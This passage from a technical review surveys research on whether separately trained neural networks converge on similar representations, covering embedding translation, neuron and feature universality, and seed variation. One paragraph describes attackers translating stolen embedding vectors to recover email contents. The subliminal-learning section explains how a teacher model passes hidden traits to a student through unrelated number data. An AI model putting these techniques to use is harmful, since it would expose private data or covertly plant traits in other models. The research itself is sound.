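Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%. In a collection this small, a picture's nearest neighbours may not resemble it much, because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries but looked for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. (Efros, who had questioned the Wikipedia test set, is a co-author.) For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures. When k grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap was stable.

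Two models that share only their grouping of items into categories would produce this pattern. Suppose both sort items into the same 100 equal categories but arrange the items within each category at random. With 1,100 items, each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models are the ten other items in its category, so the overlap is 1. With 1.1 million items, each category holds 10,999 other items. The ten nearest neighbours in each model are a random choice from these, so they overlap on average by 10/10,999, or about 0.001. If k is raised to 10,999, the overlap is 1 again.

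A larger collection might reduce the overlap between any two models that are not identical, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models of the same kind. They compared DINOv2 with CLIP's vision model, and a small OpenLLaMA with a larger one. In the large collections, the overlaps were still between 0.35 and 0.62. The two OpenLLaMA models would be expected to agree because they belong to the same family. The vision pair is the more informative control because its models had different training data and objectives.

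This also changes how to read the Aristotelian hypothesis. The neighbourhoods that passed the shuffling test were the nearest 1% of a small collection, which Koepke and colleagues regard as coarse structure. Among a million pictures, the trend with capability disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was raised to cover the nearest 1%.

Their own follow-up on ImageNet only partly supports the conclusion that just coarse structure is shared. They had Google's Gemini write 500-word descriptions of the pictures, then compared how two models ranked the distances between items. For the average positions of whole classes, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. For pictures within a single class, it was 77–85% of the level that vision models reach with each other. Relative to agreement between vision models, then,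 vision–language agreement was hardly worse on fine detail than on categories. Over all pictures at once, the figure was only 51–58%. Very full captions apparently convey some of the detail, but extra length stopped helping at around 100–250 words per caption, and vision–language pairs still agreed less than pairs of the same kind.

### Cleaner captions

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the trend on the original 1,024 pictures. They tested 55 models and looked at those stronger than Llama-3-70B, the best model in the 2024 data. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than guessing their average for every model would have. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

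In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in November that the captions were at fault. They measured the overlap between each of 21 language models and DINOv3, a newer vision model, and correlated it with the language model's score on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam.

| Captions | Correlation of overlap with MMLU score |
|---|---|
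| Short machine-written captions for web pictures (CC3M) | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Original Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Long, careful human descriptions (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The DOCCI descriptions cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The last row matters most because it shows that the trend does not depend on long captions. Herbst and colleagues conclude that it depends on captions being clean and visually informative. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in their pictures. The trend also depends on which ability is tested. The correlation was 0.73 for a science exam but not significant for school mathematics, perhaps because mathematics draws less on knowledge that pictures also contain. All of these figures use ten neighbours out of 1,024, so the trend that returned is in coarse agreement. The reply does not address the result from 15 million pictures.

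Herbst and colleagues also provided a standard for judging whether an overlap is high, which the 2024 experiment lacked. With good captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with a peak of 0.143 in their layer-by-layer comparison on the Wikipedia data. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. CLIP's picture and text encoders, which were trained together to match, reached 0.32 on one collection and 0.29 on another. A recent model built for searching across text and pictures reached 0.41 and 0.45. So an overlap far below 1 is normal even for models designed to match, and much of the original shortfall probably came from the Wikipedia captions.

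### Translating without a dictionary

All these scores rely on knowing which picture goes with which caption. A harder test is to hide the pairs and see whether two representations can be matched by their shape alone. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for uses such as search. The method, vec2vec, starts with a million vectors from one model and a million from another, computed from different passages.

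A translator network maps vectors from the first space into a shared space, then into the second. A discriminator network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. With this training alone, the translated vectors could match the distribution of real ones even if each passage had the wrong vector. Three further terms in the objective therefore penalise the translator for changing a vector when translating it to the other space and back, for changing a vector when mapping it into the shared space and back to its original space, and for altering the similarities between passages.

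To test the result, Jha and colleagues embedded new passages with both models. They counted a translation as correct if the nearest candidate vector in the second model's space came from the same passage. The table covers models built on different base networks. Three of the models shared a base network, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation.

| Test | Candidates | Correct matches, by pair of models |
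|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, on questions and answers | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is remarkable because guessing would be right about once in 8,000 attempts. The result also avoids the weakness of stitching, because the translator could use only the shapes of the two clouds of vectors. But the evidence is about models of one medium with similar objectives, and Jha and colleagues limit their "strong" hypothesis to such models. The poor matches for medical records suggest that the correspondence is looser for specialised text. Training was also unstable, and they kept the best of several runs. It needed a lot of data too, and accuracy for one pair fell to 1% with only 10,000 vectors from one of the models.

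An attacker who steals a database of vectors from an unknown model can use the method to translate them into the space of a known one. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered at least some information this way from 80% of a sample of company emails.

### Agreement up to a rotation

The vec2vec translator is a flexible network that can distort one space to fit another. A rotation is much more restrictive, because it preserves every distance and angle. If a rotation maps one model's representation onto another's, the two have the same geometry and differ only in their choice of axes.

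Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this by computing, for each word, the direction in a model's hidden activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two language models from different families on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely, and they compared these side effects across 2,499 words. In late layers, the side effects of the rotated direction had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own direction. The best unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and skew, reached 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of that map's correlation.

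The effect was much weaker between language models and image classifiers that were not trained on text. A rotated direction from a language model raised the score of the intended class by 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did, and the figure was 20% when going from classifier to language model. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes, which again suggests that the models share categories more than detail. Language may still have influenced these classifiers, because people had labelled their training pictures with nouns. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained without labels, did no better in this test than controls with randomised layers.

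### When convergence can be proved

Two theorems give conditions under which separate networks must reach the same representation. The first is about linear networks. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, consider a chain of trainable matrices inside a larger fixed network:

f(x) = M_out · W_D ⋯ W₁ · M_in · x

Training adjusts only the W matrices. Two networks can differ in their fixed matrices M_in and M_out, their depth and their width. Their data can also take different forms, as long as an invertible matrix turns one form into the other. Ziyin and Chuang show that every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, apart from rotation and scale, at the solutions that training in small random batches favours.

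This is surprising because most equally accurate solutions don't match. Suppose a hidden layer places three items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The second item is the first one's nearest neighbour. If we double the first coordinate and halve the weights applied to it, the network's output stays the same for every input, but the second item moves to (2, 0) and the third becomes the first one's nearest neighbour.

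The noise of random batches makes training favour one amount of stretch over others that are otherwise equal. On average, the noise acts like a small penalty on the size of the gradient, the slope that sets each weight change. If s is the amount of stretch along one axis, the penalty has the form a/s² + bs², where a depends on the weights entering the layer and b on those leaving it. The penalty is smallest at a single value, s = (a/b)^¼. None of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed plays a part in this.

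The result is fragile because it requires the network's remaining errors to be independent of the input, which real data rarely guarantee. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, also proves that weight decay leads to non-universal representations, and most developers of large models use weight decay.

The second theorem comes closer to working systems. Joint-embedding models learn from positive pairs, meaning two inputs that training treats as views of one thing. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun prove that a text model and a vision model reach the same representation up to a rotation under two conditions. The positive pairs must link the same states of the world equally often in both media, and the objective must have only one best solution apart from rotation. As in Huh and colleagues' derivation,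 the two models are then solving one problem under different names. If the pairs differ, the typical distance between matching items after the best rotation is at most

(2√2 / δ) · ‖K₁ − K₂‖

where K₁ and K₂ are tables of how often, relative to their overall frequencies, the pairs link each two states. The number δ measures how clearly the patterns that a model keeps stand out from those it drops.

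Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. Their training pairs a passage with its continuation, which shares the author's wording as well as the subject. The next-word objective also fixes the best representation only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. This is consistent with the weak agreement on distances.

To test the theory, Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model of 109 million parameters on pairs of different descriptions of the same picture. Its overlap with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia pictures was 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger. That comparison favors the small model, because an image-captioning system wrote two of the three descriptions of each picture, so the text already reflected what a vision system picks out. In a fairer comparison, which used the same text for both objectives,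 the paired objective reached an overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while next-word prediction needed 900 million to reach 0.111.

### What survives

The measurements support part of the claim for vision and language: the two kinds of model agree about which things belong together, mostly at the level of broad categories. This agreement is well above chance, remains after correcting for width and depth, and, with good captions, still rises with a language model's general knowledge. There is only weak evidence that the models are approaching the same distances or the same fine ordering, so Huh and colleagues' endpoint, a single kernel for both, remains a conjecture.

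Models trained on the same medium agree in much more detail than models trained on different media, but they also share the most training data. In both theorems, convergence depends on choices in the training pipeline, such as which inputs to pair and whether to use weight decay. This gives some theoretical support to Huh and colleagues' own concern that shared research habits make networks alike.

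## Neurons, features and algorithms compared across seeds

The scores in the last two sections compare whole layers, so two networks can score well even if no single part of one matches a part of the other. Researchers who study the individual parts of networks ask whether two training runs that differ only in the random seed produce the same parts doing the same jobs.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues made three speculative claims about neural networks. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, meaning directions in activation space that correspond to properties of the input. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that do a particular job. The third, universality, was that many different models converge on the same features and circuits.

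An older study, *Convergent Learning* (2015) by Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues, reached a more cautious conclusion. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, it found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same axes within them. For example, two networks might both represent the brightness and colour of a photograph, but one might have a neuron for each while the other has neurons for mixtures of the two.

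Whether universality holds affects how interpretability research should proceed. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if it does, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model. Otherwise, months of work on one network may reveal little about the next.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-studied test case is addition modulo p, where totals wrap around after p as hours do on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of the networks turned each number into a point on a circle:

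a → (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59

The frequency k, a whole number, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. A network usually has several circles, each with its own k.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found one way that networks use these circles, now known as the "clock" algorithm. The network adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

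with a similar formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Zhong and colleagues found a second method, which they named "pizza". Here the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. Each answer has its own line, and the areas closest to that line form two opposite slices of the circle. The network then doubles the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The result is

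pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two positions, which lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling that angle also gives 30°. The pizza algorithm has trouble when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

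The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which a transformer can perform with its attention mechanism (the part that weighs the elements of the input against one another). The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the strength of attention. Weak attention produced the pizza algorithm and strong attention produced the clock algorithm. The boundary between them was fairly sharp and shifted as the network got wider. Each run had its own randomly chosen attention strength, so the experiment mostly shows the effect of the training pipeline and does not show how often changing the seed alone would switch the algorithm.

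The two algorithms also don't cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task met the test for circular representations, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so some of the rest may have had imperfect circles, but others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left these mostly unexplained.

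Clock and pizza networks can both answer all 3,481 possible inputs correctly, but they respond differently to damage. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network's number representations down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for certain values of a − b. A clock network's accuracy after the same operation did not depend on a − b.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

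In McCracken and colleagues' account, a neuron works like a remainder. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for only some of the possible sums, which narrows down the answer. Neurons tuned to other frequencies narrow it down differently, and only the correct sum fits them all. If the frequency divides the modulus, the neuron picks out an exact set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 allows only what they call approximate cosets.

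The clock formula shows why a network needs several frequencies. With one circle and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores almost as much, 0.994. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks had circles with k = 17, 3 and 44, whose scores add up to 3 for the correct answer and at most 1.94 for any other. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for addition modulo n, a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to log n is enough for a clear margin. The number of frequencies in their clock, pizza and plain feed-forward networks grew roughly as log n. Across a wide range of settings, the researchers could also replace neurons with fitted sine waves without losing accuracy.

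This is good evidence for a shared method, because the abstract description's predictions came true. But the description leaves out how the network combines its two inputs, which is what distinguishes clock from pizza. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires the lower-level description.

Work on other group operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list, has had a similar history. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks solve all such tasks with one generalised version of the clock algorithm. Their evidence on universality was mixed, since the circuits all came from one family but networks learned different members of it from run to run. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.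 McCracken and colleagues see those coset circuits as another case of their method, though they only conjecture that it is universal across all groups.

Whether two of these networks are "the same" depends on the level of description. They give identical answers and arguably follow the same abstract method, but they can differ in how they combine their inputs, which frequencies they use and their individual weights.

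In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) works out when abstract machines that behave alike must also share a structure. These machines have hidden states and respond to inputs. A machine that prints 010101… needs only two states, and a four-state machine that prints the same thing merely duplicates them. But some behaviours can be produced by machines that do not reduce, even approximately, to any common simpler machine. For a broad class of behaviours, however, the smallest possible linear machines all share one structure, apart from a change of coordinates, and those with nearly the same behaviour have nearly the same structure. Trained networks usually have more capacity than they need, so this result supports convergence only to the extent that training removes the excess.

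### Matching neurons in GPT-2

Large language models are too complicated to analyse by hand in this way, so researchers count matching parts instead. Gurnee and colleagues took five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different seeds, and ran them on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it best. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other version's neurons together. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary.

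In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. In the small GPT-2, 4.2% passed, as did 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a model of similar design. Changing the seed is about the smallest change one can make to a training run, so Gurnee and colleagues treat these figures as a rough upper bound on the share to expect after larger changes.

The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Some responded to one word, some to a comma just before the current word, and others to places in Canada or Japan. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded to the letter and to words beginning with it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that such neurons tend to stay universal as training continues, and that switching them off noticeably changes the model's predictions.

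Individual neurons are probably the wrong unit for comparing networks, so a low match rate does not mean that 98% of each network is unique. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and two networks could hold the same information in different mixtures, as in the example of brightness and colour. The five medium-sized models were also organised in much the same way. In all of them, neurons that make a particular set of words more likely became common after the middle layers, and neurons that make such sets less likely outnumbered them near the final layers.

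### Features and the seed of the measuring tool

Sparse autoencoders are the most popular attempt at a better unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. It turns an activation vector h into a long list z, then tries to rebuild h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec z + b′

Here σ sets most entries of z to zero, so the decoder has to rebuild each h from a few columns of W_dec. Researchers treat each column, which is a direction in activation space, as a feature. Many features have recognisable meanings, such as adverbs of frequency or percentage signs.

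Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features depend on the autoencoder's seed. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order. They paired the features across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

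Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same language model, so their result is not evidence that language models diverge. It does matter for comparisons between models. If two autoencoders agree on only 42% of the features of a single model, then a 42% match between two models is no sign that the models differ.

The share also varies widely with the set-up, as three papers show. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares autoencoders of three sizes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) covers several language models.

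| Study | Features per autoencoder | Share matched across autoencoder seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
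| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | 8 times the model's width | 1–4% |

Larger autoencoders tend to agree less. Agreement is much lower in the last row than in the others, and the stricter matching rule used there (two features must be each other's nearest neighbours) probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that switching between matching rules made little difference, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Training length may matter more, since longer training raised agreement in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

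Gerasimov and colleagues also found that most features appeared in nearly every autoencoder, while a smaller, unstable group appeared in almost none. Removing unstable features did less harm to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also more often about surface details such as fragments of words. As a group, however, they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same region differently. The 2015 study found something very similar for neurons.

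McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did vary the seed of the language model, using nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m. When an autoencoder trained on one version was applied to another, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models, the same autoencoder worked nearly as well on the second model as on its own. This fits Murphy and Brostow's finding that a rotation captures most of the match between language models from different families. Puzzlingly, McCann also reports that 98% of feature directions matched across models before any rotation, although a large random rotation should have destroyed that match too. The models are also very small, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

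### A trait that passes through noise

Hidden differences between seeds can have practical effects that none of these counts measure. An experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), demonstrates such an effect. The title refers to a student network picking up a trait from a teacher network through training data unrelated to the trait.

The simplest version uses a small classifier of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it with 100 seeds:

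1. Build a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning.
2. Train a copy of it, the teacher, to recognise digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
3. Take a second copy with the original starting weights, the student. Show it images of random noise and train it to match only the teacher's three extra outputs.
4. Test the student on real digits.

The student never saw a digit or a label, but its accuracy averaged 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, while those with different starting weights reached 9.5%, no better than chance.

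The reason is easiest to see for a single training step. Let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights after one step on digits. On a noise image, this shifts the teacher's extra outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each extra output depends on each weight. The student still has the starting weights, so JΔ is exactly the gap it has to close. A small gradient step changes its weights by

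δ = ε JᵀJΔ

where ε is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ · δ = ε‖JΔ‖²

This is a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, and if the steps are small, it can only get better at digits or stay the same. With different starting weights, the student has a different J, and the gap also includes the original difference between the two networks. The expression is then no longer a square, so the student could get worse at digits.

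Kitkana and Arora found that the effect is weak but persistent over many steps. On 78% of steps, the student's update had a component in a direction that improved digit recognition, although the average cosine similarity with that direction was below 0.01. They then trained students with this component removed from each update. These students matched the teacher's extra outputs, which they were trained to match, about as well as the original students did, but unlike them could not read digits and had an accuracy of 10%.

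The comparison of starting weights also shows that two networks can respond very differently to the same further training. Two digit classifiers trained from different seeds might have equal held-out scores, and testing their current behaviour would not reveal which one could pass its skill to a given student through noise.

For language models, the requirement of shared starting weights is looser than it first appeared. In the usual experiment, researchers give a teacher model a preference for an animal, have it write lists of numbers, and train a student on those lists. Li and colleagues found that a student built on the same model as its teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, named the cat as its favourite animal 91% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. Cloud and colleagues had found no such transfer between independently initialised models, but *Tracing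 Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it in two families of small models. The researchers counted the students that favoured the animal more than every control student did, and measured the typical gain among those students.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls (median gain) | OLMo: students above all controls (median gain) |
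|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% (35 points) | 86% (9.6 points) |
| Starting weights only | 47% (6.0 points) | 37% (2.1 points) |
| Data only (its order for Pythia, its sources for OLMo) | 16% (1.9 points) | 48% (3.4 points) |
| Neither | 19% (0.8 points) | 37% (2.5 points) |

The single-step argument covers only the first row, because that is the only row where the teacher and student have the same weights when the teacher acquires its preference. Tang and colleagues offer part of an explanation for the other rows. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that kept only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer within a single model in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Models trained on similar text may have learned similar links between numbers and words, which could let number frequencies alone carry a preference from one model to another. The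 digit classifier has no such shared links, because its three extra outputs depend only on its random starting weights and whatever the teacher learned afterwards.

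## Repeated pre-training runs of the same language model

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of making a language model, when the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Most research on a language model uses a single pre-trained copy, because a second would cost as much as the first. A finding from that copy could be typical of the training pipeline or specific to the random seed, and the direct way to find out is to run the pipeline again with a different seed.

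### Fifty runs of Pythia

Pythia is a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each of the five smallest models nine more times, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters (weights). Including the originals, there are ten runs at each size and fifty in all. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and used the same settings and the same 300 billion tokens of English text. Each run at a given size had a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

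Training was largely consistent across seeds. At each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests followed nearly the same curve. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to identify linguistic information, such as parts of speech and people's names, from the models' activations. The classifiers did about equally well for every seed, so the models held similar amounts of this information, though not necessarily in the same form.

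Agreement on individual answers was weaker. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25% of questions, and a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small get many questions wrong. κ had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to do better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models started out preferring the same wrong answers.

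Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters. Their training error spiked and their accuracy suddenly dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues studied these failures by fitting a statistical model that sorted each run's checkpoints (saved copies) into five states, using summaries of the weights such as their average size. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The outliers entered the third state too early, never moved on to the fourth in the usual way, and fell back to an earlier one. They deviated from the normal order long before their accuracy dropped, but a reliable forecast of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the deviation was of little use as a warning.

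Failures can be more common than this. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight training runs of a small language model with an ordinary recipe. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Developers can easily spot failed runs by their worse held-out scores and discard them, but differences between runs with equal scores are harder to notice.

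### The distance between two sets of predictions

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so a comparison of top answers ignores most of its output. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full lists of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_w p(w) · log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

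Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that two models give to token w after the same text. The result is 0 if both models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Suppose that only "dog" or "cat" can come next. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 0.6 and 0.4. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.23

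Both models give "dog" the higher probability, so a test that compares only top answers would miss this difference. If the second model gave 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the divergence would be 1.76. The divergence also depends on the order of the models, and swapping them in the first example gives 0.31.

Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of Pythia runs and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and repeated the measurement throughout training. The divergence between runs went through four phases.

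| Phase | Steps | Distance between runs | State of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens get similar probabilities |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | Falls steeply | Predictions follow the overall frequency of tokens |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | Rises steeply | Predictions begin to depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Models make better use of earlier text |

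Surprisingly, the models diverge in the third phase while all of them are still getting better at prediction. This can happen if they learn things in a different order. Suppose there are two contexts, each with two possible next words, and two models both give the right word a probability of 0.5 in each. One model then learns the first context and raises the right word's probability there to 0.9, while the other does the same for the second context. Both now predict better, but the average divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.44. It returns to 0 once each model has also learned the other's context.

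Runs of larger models converged again faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged again and ended training about as far apart as they began. The trend with size may be stronger than it looks, because the five runs at 410 million parameters included one of the two outliers.

The average also hides a large difference between common and rare words. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than they had been before training. (Untrained models agree because they all give every token about the same probability.) For example, the divergence was 0.06 for "'t", as in "don't", and 2.87 for the fragment "LEY". This is likely because the training text contains many examples of common words, which leave little room for different predictions, and few examples of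 rare ones. Since nouns and verbs carry most of a text's subject matter, the average probably overstates how much the runs agree on content.

Repeated runs look more similar when compared by correlation. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six seeds of each of three architectures on the same text. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to the actual next words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. This is compatible with the KL results because, as Fehlauer and colleagues note, two models can have a correlation near 1 when one is much more confident than the other. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context also explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, so models that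 had learned only these patterns would correlate strongly.

Changing the random seed may affect a model's internal workings more than later training does. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute attention over the tokens of a document. Agreement was 0.97 between models and their instruction-following versions, but 0.82 between Pythia models of the same size trained with different seeds. The seed comparison used longer documents, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

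### Skills that depend on the seed

Runs do learn some things at different times. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, searched the Pythia checkpoints to find when each run first solved particular prompts. One prompt counted from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never solved it. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds did, but at different training steps.

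The skill appeared abruptly, when parts of the attention mechanism began attending to the right earlier positions in the text. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by copying 16 of these attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one before it. Training that looks consistent on average can therefore contain many sudden jumps whose timing depends on the seed.

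Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied when a language model reliably learns a skill. Repeating full pre-training was too expensive, so they took the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further with 80 seeds. The new data mixed news with questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it hadn't learned to give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With more than 20% exam questions, every seed learned to give valid answers. A model three times larger did so on every seed with only 10%. The seed mattered most when the model had barely enough capacity or data to learn the skill. Because the runs shared most of their starting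 weights, fully independent runs might vary more.

Separate runs also learn different things from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained several 300-million-parameter models from different seeds and averaged their predictions. This lowered the prediction error, which averaging identical models would not have done. Three models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the same text. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the gain, so one network could hold much of what the eight had learned separately. The study used only 200 million tokens, repeated many times, and seeds may matter less when text is plentiful.

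### Better models and luckier ones

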